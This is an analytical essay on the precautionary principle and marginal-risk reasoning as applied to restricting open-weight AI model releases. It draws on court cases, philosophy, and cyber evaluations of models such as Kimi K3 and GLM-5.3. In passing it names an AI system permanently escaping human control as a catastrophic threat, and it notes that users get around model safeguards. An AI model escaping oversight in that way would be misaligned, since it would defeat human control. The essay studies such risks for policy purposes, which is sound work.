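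Turner and Hartzell (2004) point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that people who take no precautions still comply with Principle 15 as long as they don't justify this by citing scientific uncertainty. A government could therefore allow an open-weight release because a restriction would cost too much. Brooks's threshold is also compatible with the wording, unless "minimum confidence" means full certainty. The July 2026 open letter is harder to reconcile with Principle 15 if the signatories meant harms that have already happened, since the principle does not let a government wait for that much certainty.

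About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version at the Wingspread conference in 1998. Under this version, people should take precautions when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". The harm need not be serious. The statement also places the burden of proof on the activity's proponent and calls for an open and democratic process that examines every alternative, including doing nothing.

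The third version is official guidance, the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). It applies when a preliminary scientific evaluation gives "reasonable grounds for concern" about dangers to health or the environment, but the data are too poor to determine the risk. Officials must first identify the possible harm and evaluate the available science as completely as they can. They may rely on a minority of scientists if those scientists are credible. The acceptable level of risk is a political decision, and officials may legitimately decide to do nothing.

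If officials act, the measure must be proportionate to the level of protection they have chosen and consistent with measures in similar fields. They must compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting, and review the measure as the science develops. The European Commission warns against aiming for zero risk, and notes that a total ban is sometimes disproportionate and sometimes the only possible response. Measures must also not discriminate arbitrarily by geographical origin. An American rule against Chinese open models would be hard to reconcile with this condition if its stated purpose was to prevent misuse and an equally capable American model remained legal. The Commission's guidance does not bind the US government, but the condition is useful for checking whether a restriction is really about danger.

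The review requirement works better for temporary restrictions on open-weight models than for temporary permissions to release them, because a government can lift a restriction when better evidence arrives but cannot recall weights that have already been published.

### The evidence condition

The philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts in every version of the principle: a damage condition, which describes the harm; a knowledge condition, which describes the evidence linking an activity to that harm; and a remedy. Changing any of these can produce a very different principle. Brooks's proposal has the same three parts.

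| Version | Harm | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full certainty is enough | Do not postpone cost-effective measures because of uncertainty |
| Wingspread statement | Any threat to health or the environment | Some causal links may remain unproven | Take precautions; the proponent bears the burden of proof |
| European Commission | Damage inconsistent with the chosen level of protection | Reasonable grounds for concern after a scientific evaluation | Proportionate measures, subject to review |
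| Manson's "catastrophe principle" | Catastrophe | Mere possibility | Whatever would avoid the catastrophe |
| Brooks | Unacceptable risk | A minimum level of confidence, with no figure | Restrict only if less costly measures fail |

Only the catastrophe principle sets no real standard of evidence, and Manson described it to reject it. He compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because disbelief might lead to eternal suffering. Critics of the wager reply that a different god might punish people who believe for that reason. Similarly, if the mere possibility of catastrophe justified banning open weights, the mere possibility that the ban would cause a catastrophe would justify lifting it.

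Turner and Hartzell note a different problem with a high evidence condition. The more evidence a rule requires before something counts as a "threat", the less it applies to the uncertain cases it was meant for. They doubt that any version can be both precise and plausible. Their criticism also applies to Brooks, since "a minimum threshold of confidence" sounds reasonable partly because it leaves the level of confidence unspecified.

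A precautionary rule sets a level of evidence at which a government should act, while Brooks sets a level below which it must not. A government can follow both rules if Brooks's threshold is no higher than the precautionary one. But suppose the precautionary rule requires action whenever there are reasonable grounds for concern about a model, and Brooks requires more, such as several experiments with consistent results. The rules then conflict over models that give reasonable grounds for concern but have not been through those experiments. So the dispute is mostly about how high the evidence threshold should be, and for which remedies.

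Some philosophers interpret precaution as a principle about how to treat evidence. Scientists usually guard more carefully against false positives (reporting an effect that does not exist) than against false negatives (missing a real one). On this interpretation, regulators should do the reverse when missing a danger could be disastrous. Critics reply that giving more weight to evidence of danger than to evidence of safety would distort people's beliefs. Others avoid this problem by changing what regulators assume rather than what scientists believe. For example, toxicologists usually set a safe dose for humans by dividing the acceptable dose in animal experiments by 100. They do not have to believe that humans are 100 times more sensitive, and they can replace the assumption when they have better data. An AI regulator could similarly assume that a model is somewhat more capable than its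 tests showed, because users will probably find ways to improve it after release.

### The Pfizer ruling

European judges have had to decide how much evidence is enough to justify a precautionary ban. In the best-known case, Pfizer challenged the EU's decision to withdraw authorisation for an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed to promote growth. Officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to it and pass that resistance to bacteria in humans, and that medicines would then stop working. The Court of First Instance upheld the ban in September 2002 (Times Higher Education, *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives*, 2002).

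The court required officials to have some scientific evidence of a risk before acting, but not proof. According to *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on its case law, the court held that officials must first carry out a risk assessment that considers how probable the harm is and how serious it would be. They may not act on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk" or on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". But the assessment did not have to supply "conclusive scientific evidence of the reality of the risk", and officials did not have to wait for the antibiotic to harm anyone.

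Applied to open-weight models, this test would rule out a restriction based only on speculation about what some future model might do. It would probably not rule out one based on careful tests in which a particular model helped novices with the difficult steps of making a pathogen, even if nobody had used a model that way outside a laboratory. The ruling therefore supports Brooks's view that speculation is not enough, but not the stricter view that a government must wait for harm. Most evidence about frontier models lies between conjecture and proof, and the court did not specify the probability or level of confidence at which evidence in that range becomes sufficient.

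The analogy is weak in one respect. Officials were worried about one main use of Pfizer's product, and farmers could raise animals without it. A frontier model has thousands of uses, so a ban would cause greater losses, and they would be harder to measure. This difference affects whether a remedy is proportionate, but not how much evidence there is of the danger.

### Permission, duty and the burden of proof

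The *Pfizer* court decided that the EU was allowed to act, but did not have to decide whether doing nothing would have been illegal. People who argue about precaution often confuse these two questions with each other and with the question of who has to produce the evidence.

If the principle only permits restriction, it protects a government from the complaint that it acted without proof. For example, judges at the World Trade Organization (WTO) have accepted that a government may in good faith base a health measure on a respected minority opinion among scientists. A government with the same evidence could also choose not to act. If the principle requires restriction, a citizen harmed by an open model could complain that the government had failed to act. EU courts have sometimes described precaution as such a duty. In a 2016 case, they expected the authorities to act once they knew of "serious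 scientific information" about possible risks from a new product.

If a rule shifts the burden of proof to the developer, the developer loses when the evidence is poor. The EU has such rules for medicines, pesticides and food additives, which companies cannot sell until they have done the scientific work to show that the products are safe. But the European Commission refuses to make this a general principle and recommends deciding case by case. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2010 on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared river. It accepted that precaution might be relevant to interpreting the two countries' treaty, but held that this did not reverse the burden of proof.

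The burden of proof can shift without a demand for absolute proof of safety, although critics often assume otherwise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more modest version, in which the proponent must show to a certain standard that the activity is safe. A government could therefore accept a precautionary duty to test frontier models and still have to prove its case before blocking a release.

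### Whether international law requires states to act

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate the risk of human extinction from AI. Their argument has four steps. First, the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law that extends beyond the environment. Second, enough leading experts are worried about AI for the risk to meet the test of a threat of "serious or irreversible damage". Third, the principle requires states to act rather than merely allowing them to. Fourth, human rights law gives this duty force, because the right to life obliges states to protect people from threats and human rights tribunals can hear complaints.

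The third step has some support in international case law. In 2011, judges at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea treated precaution as part of a state's duty of due diligence over seabed mining, and held that this duty applies where evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The fourth step draws on *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), in which the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had violated people's right to private and family life by failing to evaluate certain industrial risks seriously and inform the public. Druzin and colleagues also note that small island states said "The proof, we fear, will kill us" in the climate negotiations of the 1990s, when the science was less settled.

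The first step is less secure, and Druzin and colleagues cite much of the evidence against it. In 2006, a WTO panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. In another ruling, the WTO said that the principle still awaited "authoritative formulation", at least outside environmental law. The tribunal's opinion was about the seabed and *Tătar* was about industrial pollution, so applying them to AI is an argument from analogy that no court has tested.

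The second step relies on evidence that experts are worried, including a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This evidence points to more than a bare possibility, but a court following *Pfizer* would want to know what scientific work supports the researchers' opinion. Druzin and colleagues also write that people generally agree the risk is "non-zero", which adds little because almost any activity carries some risk.

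Even if the duty exists, it does not determine whether states should restrict open weights. The argument is about extinction, mainly from systems that humans cannot control, and closed models could also cause extinction. A state might satisfy a duty of due diligence by requiring tests, monitoring developers and cooperating with other states. Druzin and colleagues go further and would keep AI products off the market until their potential adverse effects are "fully understood". They concede that reversing the burden of proof in this way lacks sufficient international support. Taken literally, their standard would stop the release of every frontier model, open or closed, since nobody fully understands what any of them can do.

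### The charge that precaution forbids everything

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the best-known objection to the principle. He considers a strong version that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. Regulation also carries possible risks, so this version forbids both regulating and not regulating. For example, it rules out both publishing a powerful model, which might help someone start a pandemic, and keeping it closed, which might leave hospitals unable to defend their networks.

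Defenders reply that hardly anyone holds this version. Most formulations apply only to serious threats, and the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. Sunstein objects to taking precautions against every risk at once, but he himself accepts an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", under which regulators should choose the least costly way to reduce a potentially catastrophic risk when nobody can assign it a probability.

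Critics call weak versions such as Rio's trivial, arguing that no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. But people have often used the lack of conclusive proof to argue against regulating a product even when there was some evidence that it was harmful.

Adding a minimum level of evidence to the strong version would exclude far-fetched risks, but Steel shows in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that the principle could still contradict itself. If there is enough evidence that a precaution could itself cause serious harm, the principle recommends both taking the precaution and not taking it. Any threshold of confidence that governments applied to both sides would have the same problem, and Brooks avoids it only by applying the threshold to one side.

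Others have suggested considering only the danger that prompted the decision. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation to prevent infection need not consider the risk of breeding resistant bacteria. Steel rejects this view because there is no good reason to ignore a plausible and significant harm. A regulator who considered only the misuse of open models, or only the power of large AI companies, would make the same mistake.

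The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that the precautionary principle is logically inconsistent with reasonable conditions of rational choice. One is the "Archimedean" condition that, roughly, a large enough chance of a better outcome can make up for a small enough increase in the chance of a catastrophe. A strict precautionary rule, which always selects the option with the lower chance of catastrophe, doesn't allow this trade. It would forbid publishing a model that would almost certainly save thousands of lives if publication raised the chance of a catastrophe from one in a billion to two in a billion.

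In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, the philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem replies that Peterson's treatment of uncertainty is not general enough, that his version of the principle is open to challenge, and that the Archimedean condition fails if some harms and benefits have no common measure. Other critics add that Peterson assumes people can list all the outcomes and compare their likelihoods, while the principle is meant for situations where they can't. Given these replies, Peterson has not proved that the principle is incoherent in general. But his argument still counts against anyone who would refuse even the smallest increase in catastrophic risk, no matter how large the benefit.

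### A version limited to ruin

Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and three co-authors proposed a much narrower principle in 2014. It applies only to "ruin", meaning irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system until nothing is left to recover. If there is reason to suspect that an action carries such a risk, the principle requires near-certainty that it is safe before anyone goes ahead. They put genetically modified crops in this category, because modified genes can spread, but treated an accident at a nuclear power station as a local harm.

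Their reason is that people who repeatedly take a small risk of ruin will probably be ruined in the end. If each action has an independent probability p of causing ruin, the probability that at least one of n actions does so is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each action carries a 0.1% chance of ruin, the cumulative chance is about 10% after 100 actions and 63% after 1,000. Benefits from earlier actions cannot compensate, because ruin destroys them too.

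This version has had some influence. Read writes in *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk* that the Supreme Court of the Philippines relied on the precautionary principle when it ruled against genetically modified crops, and that defenders of the ruling cited recent work on the principle. The court set the ruling aside in 2016 because the field trials in question had already finished.

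Open weights resemble the crops in that copies spread and nobody can recall them, but the spread of a model is not itself ruin. The ruin principle would cover a pathogen that killed nearly everyone or an AI system that permanently escaped human control, but not a pandemic that killed 10 million people, a catastrophe from which humanity could recover. An AI system might escape control whether or not its developer had published the weights, so anyone who applied the principle to that danger would have to question building such systems at all.

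### Gardiner's conditions applied to a release

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends precaution as a rule for choosing the policy with the least bad worst outcome, but only under certain conditions. Without those conditions, the rule can be absurdly cautious. If one policy scores either 7 or 6 depending on circumstances and another scores either 15 or 5, the rule requires choosing the first because its worst score is higher, even if the second is almost certain to score 15.

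Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model that is better at biology than any existing open-weight model. The regulator can allow this or require the developer to keep the model on its own servers. The worst outcome of publication is that somebody uses the model to start a pandemic.

Gardiner's first condition is that nobody can reliably estimate the likelihoods. This is largely true of a pandemic but less clearly true of cyber attacks, because testers can compare a new model with existing ones, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. However, test scores don't give the probability of an attack.

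The decision-makers must also care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. This is the most contested condition. A hosted model preserves many of the benefits of open weights, but not the ability to inspect the weights, keep confidential data in-house or adapt the model freely. According to Brooks, developers had shared 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models alone by August 2025. Some supporters of worst-case rules answer that certain outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. That is a good answer if the gains are convenience and profit, but not if they include many lives saved by better medicines or safer hospitals.

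The riskier option must have an unacceptable worst outcome. A pandemic clearly meets this condition, but an increase in ordinary online fraud does not. The outcome must also be realistic, which is Gardiner's evidence condition. Supporters of restriction can point out that several companies could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons. Opponents can reply that failing to rule something out is weak evidence that it is realistic.

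The cautious option must also guarantee an acceptable minimum outcome. Keeping one model closed may make a catastrophe less likely, but it does not guarantee that none will happen. Another developer, perhaps in another country, might publish a comparable model. Criminals might also steal the closed model's weights or get harmful help from the hosted version.

Gardiner's conditions therefore give little support to a permanent ban. A three-month delay for testing comes closer to meeting them because everyone loses less by waiting, but it prevents a catastrophe only if testers find the danger and somebody acts on the result. Steel objects that the conditions make the decision too easy. If a measure sacrifices almost nothing and is certain to prevent a possible catastrophe, almost any sensible rule would recommend it. The decision is hard when the measure requires large sacrifices and might not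 work.

### Steel's tests applied to the same release

Steel's own version is meant for those cases. Its basic requirement is that uncertainty must not be a reason for failing to act against a serious threat. He adds two tests of proportionality. The consistency test rules out any precaution that the principle would also recommend against. The efficiency test requires the government to choose the least costly precaution that passes the consistency test.

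To apply the principle, a regulator first chooses a safety target, such as preventing any release from causing a million deaths, and then looks for the lowest evidence requirement that produces consistent advice. Accepting any imaginable route to a million deaths would set the requirement too low. The regulator would have to restrict the model because a novice might use it to make a virus, but would also have to reject the restriction because attackers might disable hospitals and power stations if defenders didn't have the model.

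Suppose the regulator instead requires a mechanism for harm that scientists find credible and that tests of the model partly support. If evaluators find that the model helps novices with difficult laboratory steps, the danger of release meets this requirement. The danger of restriction meets it only if there is comparable evidence that keeping the model closed would cause deaths on the same scale. The restriction passes the consistency test unless such evidence exists, in which case the regulator must raise the requirement or find a less harmful remedy, such as delaying public release while hospitals and security firms get early access.

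The efficiency test then counts against a ban if a milder measure would meet the target. A disclosure requirement is less burdensome than a ban, but a developer could disclose an alarming result and publish the model anyway. Compulsory testing with a power to block dangerous releases might be enough if the tests are good.

Steel's procedure starts with a low evidence requirement and raises it only as far as consistency requires, whereas Brooks allows release by default and restricts it only once the evidence reaches a threshold. The two might still agree about a particular model. But Steel's procedure, like Hill's rule, requires less evidence for a short delay than for a permanent ban, here because the delay is less likely to cause serious harm itself. Brooks's threshold would fail Steel's basic requirement if no practical test could produce enough evidence to meet it before release, because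 uncertainty would then always be a reason to do nothing.

### Whether concentration is a rival catastrophe

If keeping frontier models closed could itself lead to catastrophe, a restriction might fail the consistency test. Brooks calls this danger "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies "must rent their digital plows from a handful of companies". A regulator could not exclude this danger by basing the safety target only on deaths, since that would ignore a plausible harm in the way Steel criticises.

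Most of the harms Brooks describes are those of an ordinary monopoly. Customers can't inspect the product properly, adapt it to their needs or be sure that their data stay private. These harms are real and belong in a cost-benefit analysis, but they are not catastrophic, because governments have ways to control monopolies and could still allow open releases later.

A more serious possibility is that a company or government with sole control of the most capable AI could use it to stop elections, courts and rivals from constraining it. This might be irreversible, because anyone who wanted to reverse it would lack the power. It would meet Gardiner's conditions about as well as a pandemic does, because nobody knows the likelihood, the outcome is unacceptable, and serious people, including Amodei, consider it realistic.

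The link between this danger and a restriction on open weights is weaker. Several closed developers compete at the frontier, so keeping weights private does not by itself give one of them sole control. Open weights would make it harder for any company to cut everyone else off, but whoever owned the most chips could still run the most copies. An authoritarian government could also download the weights. Brooks accepts that open alternatives are not inevitable, because only a few rich firms may be able to afford frontier development.

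How much the rival danger matters therefore depends on the restriction. It is a serious objection to a permanent ban on open frontier models in every major country, and a weaker one to a licence, although a licence that only large firms could afford would strengthen those firms. A three-month delay for testing would hardly affect who holds power. Forecasts of AI-enabled tyranny are at least as speculative as forecasts of AI-enabled pandemics. If Brooks's threshold excludes the pandemic forecasts, an even-handed regulator would have to exclude the tyranny forecasts too, leaving only the ordinary harms of monopoly to weigh against a restriction.

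## What must be shown: risk added to what already exists

A chatbot may be able to describe how a dangerous virus spreads, but so can Wikipedia. If the chatbot adds nothing to what people can already look up, keeping its weights private protects nobody. So whatever level of confidence a rule demands, the evidence has to be about the difference a release would make. Researchers call this difference marginal risk:

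marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Suppose criminals with existing tools have a 2% chance each year of causing a certain kind of disaster, and a new open-weight model would raise this to 2.1%. The marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points a year. (This and later examples use invented figures.) The relative increase is 5%, but that figure doesn't show how much risk the model adds. A model that doubled a one-in-a-million risk would add far less danger than this one.

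The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* described a "high-level consensus" in favour of judging open models by their marginal risk. When the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) studied open weights in 2024, commenters as different as Meta and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security urged it to consider marginal risk. They could agree so easily partly because the idea does not define "without the release".

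### Six steps, applied to one threat

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing marginal risk, based on how security engineers analyse threats to computer systems. One of its examples is automated vulnerability detection, in which attackers use software to find exploitable flaws in other software.

1. Name the threat and the people who might carry it out. Here they could be lone hackers, small groups or hackers working for a state.
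2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers have long had automated tools, such as "fuzzers", which feed a program strange inputs until something breaks. An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to worry about all of them.
3. Describe the existing defences. Companies layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything, run the same tools on their own software, and pay outsiders who report flaws.
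4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which attackers had successfully used one for this purpose. Closed models were easier to monitor, but a company that saw a customer hunting for flaws could not easily tell an attacker from a security researcher.
5. Estimate how easily defenders could adapt. Researchers had already used language models to improve a popular fuzzer, and defenders had better access to their own systems than attackers did.
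6. State the assumptions. This analysis assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models would not change the balance dramatically.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. Following the same steps, they reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Open image models had made it much easier for non-experts to produce such pictures, people had already suffered from them, and many of the models could run on a phone. The marginal risk of open models therefore depends on the threat, so a regulator needs a separate estimate for each one.

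The cyber estimate now looks dated. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Using Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, the model produced working one-click exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. This weakens the assumption that defenders can easily adapt, since attackers can use the fixes themselves to locate the flaws. Neither finding is a full estimate of marginal risk. Open-source agents can run on closed models, and a full estimate would also have to account for what an attacker could have done with a closed model,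 or by hand, for the same money.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps of their framework and found the analysis incomplete in six of the studies. Supporters of open release can fairly conclude that those six studies, on their own, did not show added risk, but they cannot conclude from this that the risk was low. Even when researchers complete every step, the framework covers only threats that somebody has thought of and provides no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release.

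### Which baseline to use

NTIA counted a risk from open weights as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from closed weights, from other technology such as search engines, and from open weights already in circulation. The same model can look dangerous against one of these baselines and harmless against another.

Web search is the easiest baseline to exceed. A trial that compares people using a new model with people using only a search engine measures everything that AI has added so far. That helps a health ministry decide how much to spend on defences, but it is little help in judging how much risk a particular release adds if people can already download a model that is nearly as good.

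The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, allows the other two comparisons. It describes a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, previously the most cyber-capable open-weight model, reached step 11, and the best American closed models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 therefore added a good deal to what people could do with earlier open models, but nothing to what the best closed models could do.

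However, attackers may not be able to use a closed model's full abilities. The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have those safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. So Kimi K3 might be the most useful of these models to a criminal whom the closed developers would refuse or ban, despite its lower score. But Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, because users sometimes get around their safeguards too. If criminals can do this reliably, the closed baseline is close to 28.5. Testers who use closed models as a baseline therefore have to measure how well the safeguards work as well as how capable the models are.

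Because NTIA required all three comparisons, a release's risk counted only if it exceeded the highest of the three baselines. NTIA wanted to avoid stricter rules for open models than for alternatives with similar risks and benefits. It added that the existence of equally unsafe systems did not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. That warning is hard to reconcile with the comparisons, because a regulator who ignores every risk that existing systems share has no reason to object to another equally unsafe model.

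### How small increases accumulate

Suppose a regulator blocks any release that would add more than 10% to the current risk. Ten releases follow, and each adds 5% to the risk left by the last. All ten pass, but the risk at the end is 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63, times what it was at the start. If the chance of disaster was 2% a year to begin with, it grows like this:

| Release | Increase over the previous risk | Increase over the original risk | Chance of disaster per year |
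|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5% | 5% | 2.10% |
| 2nd | 5% | 10% | 2.21% |
| 4th | 5% | 22% | 2.43% |
| 8th | 5% | 48% | 2.95% |
| 9th | 5% | 55% | 3.10% |
| 10th | 5% | 63% | 3.26% |

The *International AI Safety Report* was more cautious about marginal risk in its 2026 edition than in the previous one. Bengio and colleagues described the concept as "one approach", called it complex in practice, and warned that small increases can compound into a substantial rise in total risk "even if the marginal risk associated with each release appears acceptable".

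Developers also reason this way. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that the safety policies of at least six AI companies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's policy, for example, let the company adjust its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection, as long as this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Meta's most serious category covered a model only if the threat would not occur without "this particular model". If two equally dangerous models were available, neither would fall into this category, because the threat could occur with the other.

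*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the concept "justifies unacceptable risk-taking". To adapt an example from the discussion there, suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is 99.2%. If one developer stopped, it would still be 96%. Each developer can therefore correctly say that its own work adds only 3.2 percentage points to the risk.

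Other industries also compare new risks with existing ones. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as what already exists. But a new signalling system usually replaces an old one, whereas earlier open-weight models remain available after a new one is released. Williams and colleagues point out that two models with different strengths may also be more dangerous together than either is alone, which testing them one at a time would not reveal.

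Requiring high confidence in the evidence makes it harder to stop risk from accumulating across releases. Suppose each of ten releases raises the risk by 5% over the one before, and the available tests can reliably detect only changes of more than 20%. If testers compare each model with the previous one, they will never detect the increase, and a regulator who needs confident evidence will approve all ten. If they compare each model with the situation before the first release, they can detect the accumulated increase at the fourth.

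The risk does not have to accumulate. If defenders improved enough between releases to cut it by 5% each time, it would end up slightly below where it started. The moving baseline is also appropriate for some decisions. Blocking the tenth release would only keep the annual risk at 3.10% instead of 3.26%, because nobody can recall the first nine. The regulator's mistake is to judge each of the ten releases separately without ever considering a rule that covers them all.

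### Fixed dates and ceilings

One remedy is to measure every release against a baseline from a fixed date. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, contrast a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available. They found that developers were inconsistent about which one they used. With a fixed date, the 10% limit in the example would stop the second release, which would bring the total increase to 10.25%.

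Another fix is a ceiling on total risk. If society would tolerate at most a 3% chance of disaster a year, the regulator would stop the ninth release. But a ceiling requires an estimate of total risk, which Williams and colleagues note is much harder to measure than a difference between two models, because catastrophes are rare and there is little data on them. A regulator may be fairly sure that one model is more useful to attackers than another and still have no idea whether the annual risk is 0.3% or 3%.

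Both repairs can also block a model that adds no risk, if earlier releases have already used up the allowance. A regulator could avoid this by blocking a model only when the total is over the limit and the model itself adds a measurable amount, but increases too small to measure would then get through again. Alaga and Chen put less emphasis on blocking models. They recommend that developers say which baseline they use, be more open about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total before it becomes unacceptable.

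*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas. It comes from Z.ai and the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, so one of its two sponsors sells the kind of model it covers. It sets fixed "red lines" at which a developer suspends a release, and advises developers to review their thresholds periodically in case capabilities have built up. But it also bases the amount of testing on how far a model is behind the most capable closed models, with only light measures for those well behind. As closed models improve, a model well behind them in two years could be more dangerous than any model available today. Only the red lines and periodic reviews would catch that, and both depend on the developer applying them honestly.

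### Whether a restriction would reduce the danger

A release may add a serious risk that a restriction cannot prevent. Dries Buytaert, the founder of the open-source web publishing software Drupal, covers both points in a test he proposed in July 2026. Buytaert (2026), in *Responsibility follows control*, argues that a government should not block a release without "clear evidence" that the answer to both of these questions is yes:

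1. Would the release make catastrophic harm much easier than it already is with closed models and other available tools?
2. Would blocking it meaningfully reduce that danger, and not just move access to another country or distribution channel?

Buytaert defines catastrophic harm as mass casualties or something comparable, which excludes fraud and ordinary abuse. His test applies only to blocking a release, which he would consider only if product safeguards and rules on use could not prevent the danger in time. For everything else, he prefers to place duties on whoever controls the relevant decision, such as requiring the developer to test the model and making the company that builds a product on it responsible for permissions. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model was dangerous enough to meet the test, but he thought it was "just a matter of time".

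This threshold is more precise than Brooks's because it specifies the harm, the comparison and the restriction, but it leaves "clear evidence" undefined. It is also stricter than it looks, because a government that was 80% confident of a yes to each question, on independent grounds, would be only 64% confident of a yes to both. A series of models that each made catastrophe slightly easier would also avoid restriction, since none would make it "much easier" than the one before.

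As NTIA pointed out, restrictions work best on weights not yet widely released. An American ban on using Kimi K3 would therefore come too late. For an unreleased model, the benefit of blocking release depends mainly on whether somebody else will publish an equivalent, and how soon.

A foreign developer may not publish a model's weights immediately, though people often assume it would. Z.ai first gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled settings and, according to Tse and colleagues, published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A government that blocked a similar model at home would therefore have gained some time but could not have kept the capability out of circulation.

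If every government refuses to act because another country's developers will publish anyway, all of them may be less safe than if they had acted together. This is the same problem as with the three developers, and it is why Amodei wanted testing to be global. A national restriction might still be worthwhile if it made an international agreement more likely, but Buytaert's standard of clear evidence would probably exclude such a political forecast.

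### The lag between open and closed models

The time a restriction might gain depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. Testers measure this lag by finding the closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and counting the months between their release dates. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI considers the longer attacks weaker evidence because it used fewer of them. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

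CAISI also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 in cyber capabilities, but comparable overall to GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's method differs from AISI's, so this estimate does not prove that the gap has widened again, but it is a reason not to assume that the gap will keep shrinking.

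The estimated lag can differ by months depending on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on LessWrong, found a lag of roughly four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers can train their models towards tests they can see. GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, which by itself would suggest no lag. AISI, however, thinks its own set-up slightly underestimates open models because it did not try to get the best possible performance out of them.

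When progress is fast, a short lag can still be a large gap in ability. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 open models trailed closed ones in general capabilities by an average of four months, but in that time closed models had improved about as much as they did from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the especially large jumps in hacking ability it saw in two closed models in April 2026.

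Opponents of restriction can use the short lag to argue that blocking a release achieves little. Suppose criminals using a new open model would cause 100 deaths a month for two years, until defences caught up, for a total of 2,400. If a foreign developer released an equivalent model five months after the first, blocking the first would prevent 500 of those deaths. It would prevent fewer if criminals were already getting the same help from closed models.

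Supporters can answer that 500 lives may well justify a five-month delay. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. A three-month delay on every leading open release would extend that time from 4–7 months to 7–10 months. But the leading open-weight models in these tests, GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi, are all Chinese, so a delay that bound only American developers would add almost no preparation time.

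The lag also limits how good the evidence can be. NTIA feared in 2024 that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after the models were out. Closed models partly solve this, because researchers can study a dangerous capability in them before an open model has it. If the lag is ten months, researchers might have time to recruit volunteers, run a careful trial and repeat it, but if it is four months they probably would not, and a regulator who insisted on the repeated trial would usually get the result after the open release.

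## What experiments show about biological and cyber misuse

Misuse of an AI model causes harm only if the model has a dangerous ability, the ability helps a real attacker, and the attacker then succeeds. Experiments can test a model's abilities fairly well, but they seldom test whether those abilities help an attacker, and nobody can ethically test whether a real attack would succeed. Ability, help and harm each need a separate rating, because a single rating for "biological risk" or "cyber risk" would hide these differences.

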